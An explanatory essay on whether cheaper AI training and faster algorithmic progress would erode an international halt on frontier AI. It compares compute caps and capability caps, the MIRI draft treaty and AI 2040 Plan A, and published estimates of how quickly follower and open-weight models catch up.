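# Does the spread of cheaper AI capability undermine a halt at the frontier?

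## What a halt would forbid, and the two claims about spreading capability

A halt on frontier AI would be an enforced rule against training any AI system more capable than the best one that exists when the rule begins. Its supporters mostly fear that some future system will be able to disempower humanity permanently, and they want time to learn how to build such a system safely before anyone builds one. A common objection is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Several companies can build this year what only one rich company could build last year, so a halt would have to restrain more and more people until it failed. Others reply that this objection confuses building what already exists with building something better. Deciding who is right requires knowing how developers make a system more capable and exactly what a halt would stop them from doing.

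### Where capability comes from

The AI systems discussed here are models, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A program gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next fragment, and the program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, translate and program. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions and work through long problems.

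Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion fragments therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs use far more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as its predecessor GPT-2.

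An AI model's capability depends on data and method as well as compute. The quality of the data matters as well as the amount. Method covers the design of the model, the training schedule and everything else that determines how much a model learns from each operation, so a better method can reach the same capability with fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on a historical estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Some single inventions save much more than the average. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

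The combined effect of compute and efficiency can be approximated as their product. If a new method triples efficiency, 10^24 FLOP achieves what 3 × 10^24 FLOP did before. The approximation is rough, since some methods save more in large runs than in small ones, but it is good enough to show what a limit on compute does and does not restrict.

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. "General" excludes programs that excel at only one thing, such as chess. People often use "the frontier" for the companies too, but here it means only the level of capability. A halt sets a ceiling, called the cap, at the frontier's level on the day the halt begins. A developer or user is at the cap if their system is as capable as the halt allows, and above it if their system is more capable.

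### A cap on compute and a cap on capability

A halt can limit either what a system can do (a capability cap) or the size of its training run (a compute cap). Drafters care about capability, but nobody can reliably predict it before training. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run in advance, and an inspector can check it while the chips are running, but a compute cap relies on the size of the run as a proxy for capability.

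Suppose that a halt begins when the best system in the world took 10^26 FLOP to train, and that the treaty simply bans larger runs. Two years later a team discovers a method that gets three times as much out of every operation. It trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, not one operation more, and the result is roughly what 3 × 10^26 would have produced with the old methods. Nothing so capable existed when the halt began. Under the compute cap the team has done nothing wrong; under a capability cap it has broken the halt. A capability cap would have left it one lawful use for the discovery, which was to reproduce the old frontier at a third of the cost. (Economists of AI call the cheaper route to an old level the access effect, and the better model for the same outlay the performance effect.)

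*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty, proposed a ban on systems above 10^24 FLOP and, in a separate clause, a ban on human-level AI however little compute it took. Miotti described the FLOP figure as a proxy for capability and provided for yearly reviews, because he expected dangerous systems to need less compute as methods improved. Regular cuts to the limit would make a compute cap behave more like a capability cap, but they would also extend the ban to much smaller runs. If methods improve threefold each year and the limit falls to match, a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP reaches 10^22 in a little over four years, and runs of that size are within reach of a university laboratory.

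### The MIRI draft

The most worked-out proposal for a halt is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present techniques as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its Executive Council and bring in other states over time. A technical body would watch over chips and training runs. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the same draft, adds a separate limit for post-training. The limits together are these:

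| What the draft limits | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| Training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training run | below 10^22 FLOP | free |
| Post-training | above 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |
| Chips in one cluster | more than 16 H100-equivalents | allowed only in monitored facilities |

An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips that computes as fast as one H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for data centres. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The rule on clusters would require owners to move the chips to a site where inspectors have physical access, rather than just declare them and keep them on their own premises.

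The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. An H100 in practice delivers perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, would have to run continuously for about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes them impractical for breaking the main ban. The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. The coalition therefore could not count on chips used for runs in the middle band already being under inspection, and it would depend more on developers to report those runs. Developers who report a run must hand over their code, data and compute estimate, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and accept that the technical body may pause the run.

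People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems for medicine or self-driving cars. The main ban covers training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that may be lower than readers expect. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues class as near the frontier of its day, took about four times that much compute. GPT-4 took twenty times the limit, and by 2025 about thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP. The draft would thus forbid new runs on the scale of models already in service, which makes it stricter than a halt needs to be.

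Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale of training the danger begins, and because methods will have improved by the time anyone signs, so a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model than it does today. The gap between the limit and the frontier acts as a buffer. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, it would be a little under three years before a lawful run could match GPT-4, and longer before one could match the stronger models that have followed. A lawful run could produce new capabilities only after that. To guard further against better methods, the draft lets the technical body test new models and revise the thresholds based on the results, and it requires signatories to restrict research into more efficient general-purpose training.

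### Plan A: a slowdown that lets others catch up

A plan to hold back the frontier can still let others catch up to it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario of what they think governments should do. In this scenario, called Plan A, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

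Plan A begins with something close to a halt. The United States and China declare their chips and stop all training of new models while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a capability cap. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, both countries raise the cap together, training in data centres that each side can audit. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most gifted humans until researchers know how to make stronger systems safe. The plan intends for others to catch up under supervision, because a wide spread of capability keeps any one company or state from dominating the rest. But according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan advises against publishing the parameters of frontier models, since a hidden project could use them to speed up its own research.

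The two proposals treat better methods in opposite ways. MIRI's team would keep new ones from being discovered or shared. The AI Futures Project would have companies disclose them and let a consortium of states decide which are too dangerous to use. Its proposal also lets the world's stock of compute grow, which critics have focused on. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, puts the growth at a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress five times faster. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the resulting burst would be 25 times faster than one without the build-up. These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, but a deal that allows more chips does leave less time to react when somebody breaks it.

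At the end of September 2026 no halt was in force, and the United States and China were not publicly negotiating one. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article from that month, described their existing talks as covering financial stability and misuse by malign actors. After the two presidents met, analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk overshadowed by competition.

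### The two arguments

The claim that cheaper AI defeats a halt usually comes as a single sentence. Spelled out, it needs several steps:

- **A1.** Matching a level of capability that someone has already reached gets cheaper every year.
- **A2.** The number of actors who can train a system at the cap therefore keeps growing during a halt. *(Disputed.)*
- **A3.** An actor who can train a system at the cap can soon train one above it. *(Disputed.)*
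- **A4.** A halt must therefore bind an ever larger number of actors.
- **A5.** No enforcement can keep pace with that growth. *(Disputed.)*
- **A6.** So the halt fails.

The reply runs:

- **B1.** A halt binds only those who would exceed the cap. Matching the cap breaks no rule.
- **B2.** Exceeding the cap takes a large amount of compute, and will do so for as long as the halt has to last. *(Disputed.)*
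- **B3.** Other states can detect compute on that scale. *(Disputed.)*
- **B4.** Once they detect a violation, they stop it before it produces a system above the cap. *(Disputed.)*
- **B5.** So the halt holds.

Hardly anyone denies A1, though estimates of the rate differ. A2 is less certain than it looks, because the trend comes from years in which the leaders kept advancing and followers could learn from them. B1 is true by definition of a capability cap, but it needs a qualification under the MIRI draft, because a developer who matched the frontier with a training run above 10^24 FLOP would break the rule without exceeding the frontier. B1 also leaves open whether a system at the cap is safe for many people to have. Even if everyone complied with a halt, whoever had such a system could still be able to do a great deal of harm.

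The case for B3 rests on how unusual AI hardware is. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and MIRI points out that most of them depend on three firms. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML alone supplies TSMC's machines. Estimates of how much a determined state could still hide vary with the size of the project. B4 depends on breakout time, the time an actor needs to produce a system above the cap once it starts to break the halt. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout time may be short under their draft, because it lets existing chips survive. They think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled both the chips and the factories.

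The two arguments can both be right, in different years. Astral Codex Ten accepts that today's giant data centres are hard to hide, but also that once a dangerous system fits on academic-grade hardware, no agreement between distrustful states can work, "because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers". MIRI's team also expects a halt to become harder to enforce, and wants to restrict research for that reason. Neither concludes that a halt is useless. A halt that fails after thirty years may have lasted long enough if safety research needed twenty, so B2 has to be true only for a limited period.

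The first argument fails without A3, the premise that people most often leave out. A thousand actors at the cap do not threaten the rule if none of them can go further. Scher and colleagues come close to addressing this premise when they argue that a halt must cover every country. They write that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without binding the rest, the next closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both figures are times to reach the present frontier. Scher and colleagues add in a parenthesis that it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

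## Reaching an old level and exceeding the frontier

Whether an actor who matches the frontier can soon pass it depends on how cheaper training affects actors with different budgets. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2025) explains this effect, and later writers on AI agreements have drawn on its account.

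### One gain in efficiency, two effects

The account relates money to performance in two steps. First, i dollars buy b = f_h(i) operations of compute, where f_h represents the price performance of hardware. Those operations then produce performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the efficiency of the training method. Performance as a function of money spent is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve with time. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI hardware doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

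On a graph of performance against spending, the curve rises, and a gain in efficiency moves the whole curve. The curve shifts left at any given level of performance, so that level costs less and more actors can afford it (the access effect). It also shifts up at any given budget, so everyone who spends the same as before gets a better model (the performance effect). Since both effects describe the same shift, a method that makes the old frontier cheaper for a follower will usually make a better model possible for the leader.

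Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. Suppose that a model can find flaws in software once its performance reaches a certain level. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches that level first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor is well beyond it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between the leader's discovery of a capability and its wide reproduction a "critical period", which governments can use to prepare defences.

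That conclusion assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements in efficiency, nobody obtains a capability except by training a model, and performance has no ceiling. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead, while theft and the publication of model parameters narrow it.

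*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers some evidence that leaders have set new levels of capability largely through larger training runs, while followers have reached old levels largely through better methods. The paper estimates how far compute, shared progress in methods and the skill of individual developers explain the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many academic subjects. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Methods mattered far more at lower levels, where the least compute with which a major developer could reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

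This does not prove that the frontier cannot move without more compute, because the leaders had more compute every year and used it. Mertens and colleagues also estimate that shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. By their figures, that alone would raise the score of a model trained with the same amount of compute from 50% to about 67%. The leaders gained much more from scale, but a compute cap would have allowed all of this shared progress. The condition of equal access also looks doubtful, since among smaller models some developers got up to 61 times as much out of each operation as others did.

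### What changes when the leaders stop

The conclusion that leaders stay ahead no longer holds when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so even the best-funded laboratory can no longer build a much better one than a student can. Once leaders get close to a ceiling, further efficiency helps them little, while followers keep catching up. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only twenty commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary.

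A halt creates a legal ceiling. Leaders who comply get no performance effect, only lower costs, while the access effect continues for everybody below them. Followers therefore gather at the ceiling. Unlike a technical ceiling, which nobody can pass, a legal one holds only those who obey it or whom somebody stops. Pilz and colleagues, who briefly discuss this kind of pause, think it would probably work only while few actors have access to the dangerous capabilities, and that a long pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

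Suppose that reaching the frontier takes 10^26 FLOP on the day the halt begins, and that better methods cut the compute needed to reach any given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Three is at the low end of the published estimates, which *The Closing Window* (2026) puts at 3 to 60. One actor has a compute budget of 10^26 FLOP per training run, another has only 10^25, and neither budget grows.

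| Years into the halt | FLOP needed to match the cap | What a 10^25 run achieves, in FLOP at day-one efficiency | What a 10^26 run achieves, in FLOP at day-one efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^27 |

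The smaller actor starts a factor of ten behind the leader and makes up that factor in ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. Without a halt, the leader would by then be training models worth 10^27 FLOP at the old efficiency and would still be ten times ahead. With a halt that the leader obeys, the two are level after 2.1 years. After three years, the smaller actor can build the most capable model in the world, using no more compute than it had on the first day. Unless the halt also binds the smaller actor, it will pass the cap by continuing its existing work.

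Every further tenfold cut in the budget adds 2.1 years. An actor with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would match this frontier after 4.2 years. An actor whose budget is fixed in dollars rather than operations would catch up faster, provided that it could still buy chips. If hardware improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, the combined gain would be a factor of 4.2 a year, and the delay for each tenfold gap in budget would fall to about 1.6 years.

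The threefold yearly gain is an assumption, and a halt could slow it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that limits on compute may also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need compute to test them. If the yearly gain were 1.5-fold, the smaller actor would need 5.7 years instead of 2.1. It might also gain less than a large developer would from the same discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that most of the measured progress since 2012 came from changes that help large runs more. Both effects could delay the smaller actor, but it would still reach the old level as long as some progress carried over to small budgets.

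Matching the frontier is different from exceeding it on any given date, but a fixed compute cap does not preserve that difference. On the first day of this halt, an actor with 10^25 FLOP cannot build anything close to the existing frontier, let alone something better. Over time, though, even the leader can exceed the old frontier by using better methods in lawful runs of the same size. Something similar has already happened without a halt. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A cap on total training compute at GPT-4.5's level would have allowed GPT-5.

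*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for building the means to pause AI, grants that new methods "would soon render any fixed threshold outdated" and wants regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that inspectors must monitor a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start, to detect training to a given level of capability. Both remedies get harder as the training runs needed to reach that level shrink. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days. After four years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, about 360 chips could achieve the same result in the same time.

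### Would small budgets catch up without a halt?

In the calculations so far, followers catch up because the leaders stop. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models built on small budgets will approach the performance of those built on large ones even if the leaders never stop. If they are right, this affects both how long a lead in compute can protect anyone and what an actor would gain by breaking a halt.

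They start from loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Lower is better. Experiments suggest that the loss of a well-designed model follows roughly

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is training compute. The 1.7 is a floor, because no model can predict human writing perfectly. The small exponent means steep diminishing returns: halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute.

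Two developers begin with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every later model too. The other multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by 2.8, so effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for its rival. After t years the difference in their losses is

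ΔL = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)].

The gap widens at first, peaking at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the richer developer is buying over 300,000 times as much compute as the meek one, but its advantage is smaller than it was in the third year. The gap shrinks because both developers are approaching the same floor, and the richer one got close to it first.

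Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulators have a "governance window" while large developers are clearly ahead, and that limits on total compute may not be enough afterwards. Lynch said in an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

The evidence for this is thin so far. On a public leaderboard, models that are cheap to run drew closer to the best models. But Gundlach and colleagues had no good figures for training compute, and when they used the number of parameters as a stand-in, the gap looked constant or even growing. They call the data inconclusive. They also doubt that the argument covers models that learn by trial and error or from text generated by other models, because such models are no longer just imitating a fixed body of human writing. This exception is large, because an argument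 about predicting human text could easily fail to cover developments like the post-training behind GPT-5.

A further difficulty is that a small difference in loss can make a large difference in usefulness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain this with long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task. The model then has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. Raising its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lengthens that task from about 69 steps to about 690.

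Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately repetitive task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The simple formula doesn't account for one result, which is that models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem and could carry out much longer tasks.

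The MIT group has since qualified its conclusion. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include all three authors from the earlier paper, prove that the performance gap between a fixed budget and a growing one always closes eventually if performance has an upper limit. If it has no limit, then under mild assumptions the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extraordinarily slow. Percentage scores have an upper limit, but the length of task that a model can complete may not, so the bigger spender can keep pulling ahead on that measure. Chess shows both effects. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute doesn't help an engine beat humans, but it still helps in beating other engines.

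### What exceeding the cap would be worth

Exceeding a cap could be valuable enough for a developer to risk sanctions, even if compute has the poor returns described in the Meek Models argument. That argument is about the gap between two developers who both keep improving, whereas a cap stays where the frontier was when the halt began. In the example above, the meek developer removes about 88% of its initial loss above the floor within ten years, on a budget that never rises. Its rival's extra spending adds little by then, but both have gained a great deal by going far beyond what either could do at the start.

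A violator's gain therefore depends on how far the cap is below the point where further improvement stops being useful. If the gap is small, actors give up little by complying with a halt, and few will be tempted to cheat. But the halt also prevents little, and the main danger comes from what people can already do at the cap. If the gap is large, the first actor to break the halt could gain a lot, and actors with modest budgets could gain much of it later. For abilities without an upper limit, a large covert project would also keep an advantage over smaller ones as long as it could keep adding compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute. If so, a large project would be even more rewarding.

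CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raised the possibility in 2023 that modest gains in performance would unlock valuable or risky capabilities. Fogelson and colleagues make a related point about harms that arise once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. For these harms, who has crossed the threshold matters much more than how far the leader is beyond it. If methods and hardware keep improving, developers with small budgets will cross it too, and limits on compute will only have delayed them.

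The same reasoning applies to the danger level, the capability at which a system could permanently disempower humanity. Suppose reaching it at today's efficiency would take a thousand times the compute used at today's frontier. If efficiency triples every year, an actor who can run 10^26 FLOP reaches the danger level after 6.3 years, and one who can run 10^25 FLOP reaches it after 8.4. The thousand is only an illustration, since nobody knows where the danger level lies. But at this rate of efficiency gains, a tenfold advantage in compute saves about two years wherever the danger level is.

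## How fast followers catch up, and whether they would if the leaders stopped

If methods get three times as efficient each year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years to match the leader's current capability. Recent estimates of the yearly gain are several times higher, and at 20-fold a year the same actor would need only about nine months. But these estimates come from a period when followers always had a leader ahead of them, which they would not have under a halt once they reached the cap.

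### Two rates of progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. Measuring it requires each model's release date, test score and estimated training compute. If the first model to reach a certain score used 10^25 FLOP and another reached it a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress that year was tenfold.

Frontier progress is how much the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute rises each year because of better methods. Measuring it directly would require a model trained with the methods of 2012 and the compute of 2023, which nobody has trained. Researchers instead train small models of different sizes with the old methods, fit a curve to the results and extend it to sizes that nobody tried, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the curve holds at those sizes.

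Catch-up progress and frontier progress can happen at very different rates. A follower knows that the goal is attainable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can use existing models to produce training data. A developer at the frontier has none of these advantages. Under a halt, the rate of catch-up progress determines how soon others reach the cap, and the rate of frontier progress determines how soon an actor with a fixed amount of compute could exceed it.

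### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. This figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the gains from post-training that have driven much of the progress since.

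MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. Aaron Scher, who wrote it and also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, combined estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. At five-point intervals on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the minimum was falling. At a score of 20, eight such models appeared between March 2023 and July 2025, and the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year. At a score of 40, it fell 16.5-fold a year. The median across all levels was 16-fold a year, while a mean that gave more weight to levels with more models was nearly 60-fold.

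Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10^23, an elevenfold reduction. Even so, he expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, rather than 60-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200.

An essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains why the published estimates are so uncertain. The estimates' error ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Trend lines like Scher's are often fitted to only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and got similar results with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone implies a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

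The alternative is to assume a formula relating compute, time and capability, and fit it to all the models at once. In 2025 Ho and colleagues got about sixfold this way. Such results depend on the formula being right. The essay's author admits assuming, in an earlier paper, that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate. Neither approach captures post-training well, because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. The essay's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

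| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to make up a tenfold gap in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | mainly a fitted formula, pretraining only | 3× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | fitted formula | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | judgement from all the evidence | 10× | 12 months |
| Scher, median | lines through the cheapest models | 16× | 10 months |
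| Scher, forecast | judgement from all the evidence | 20× | 9 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | lines through the cheapest models | about 60× | 7 months |

The last column is simple arithmetic, and it understates the disagreement. The wait would range from 40 months at the bottom of Scher's interval to five months at the top.

### Objections to the fast estimates

The rates in Scher's analysis vary enormously from one level to the next. When he used only the compute estimates he trusted most, he got 1.15-fold a year at one level and over 19,000-fold at another. After he posted the analysis online, one critic objected that such results discredited the method. Scher replied that he couldn't be confident in any particular number, which was why his interval was so wide, but that nine of the twelve levels in his main analysis still showed rates above tenfold a year.

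The critic also suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both had used so much compute for what they could do that almost any later model would look efficient. When Scher removed them, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The worry was reasonable, though. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, reached it about a week later with far less compute, even though training had not become many times more efficient in that week.

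Scher accepted that newer models may score higher partly because developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks and because the questions leak into training data over time. Both effects would make catch-up look faster than it is.

They disagreed more about reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. These models get higher scores from the same training compute, but they cost more to run. In the Alibaba comparison, the newer model generated about 60 million fragments of text to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one, and cost roughly ten times as much. The critic argued that training compute was therefore no longer a good measure of cost. Scher considered reasoning a real improvement in method, as the transformer had been. He added that running costs are small for anyone determined to do harm, and cited a paper that put the cost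 of a successful software exploit at about $24.

Scher's way of counting is more relevant to a halt that caps training compute, because such a cap doesn't limit the compute used to run a model. A method that shifts compute from training to use therefore makes it easier to reach and exceed the level of capability the cap was meant to prevent.

### A forecast that nobody can settle

Despite their disagreement, Scher and his critic made similar predictions about how far training compute would fall in a year. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that one year later, the least compute used to train a model with a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. His critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, with an 80%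 interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

The date has passed, but nobody can settle the forecast as worded, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the tests in its index. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a score of 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models then available. On that scale, a score of 65 would be far beyond what DeepSeek's model could do. The index has changed again since then, and Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, describes a version 5.0 with nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

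A different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), allows a rough check. It combines many benchmarks into one score. In *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, Epoch AI gives that model 144 points. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each fragment of text. Epoch AI gives it 144.9 points, with an uncertainty range of 141 to 151, but no figure for its training compute. If Alibaba used about as much as it did for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier model of similar size, the training compute needed to reach this score fell about fivefold in five months.

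That would be within both intervals seven months before the deadline, and other small models may have done better since. The evidence is weak because the compute figure is a guess. It fits a rate well above threefold but cannot show whether 13 or 20 was closer.

### How many months behind

It is easier to measure how far followers lag in time than how much compute they save, because measuring the lag doesn't require knowing how a company trained its model. Most measurements cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the models. The best open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies, while the frontier models are closed and American.

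Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. For each day, it took the best open model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The test is lenient because an open model counts as level even if it scores higher in only 5% of simulated comparisons. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

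Public tests probably understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Part of the difference between public and private tests may be an artefact, because testers often keep private questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can lower the scores.

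Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see the trend differently in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They think nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas the open models of mid-2026 can handle many of the programming tasks people pay Anthropic for. So a follower can score close to the leader before its model is of much practical use, and followers can become more useful even as the gap in scores widens.

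The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of how well models can hack. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI cautions that two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published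 in October 2026, gives a newer figure based on tests of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

Open models' average lag behind the frontier across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months as of June 2026, although some observers expect the gap to vanish. Because of this flat average, Dborin (2026) did not take seriously the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, which came from extending the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero. On that date, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

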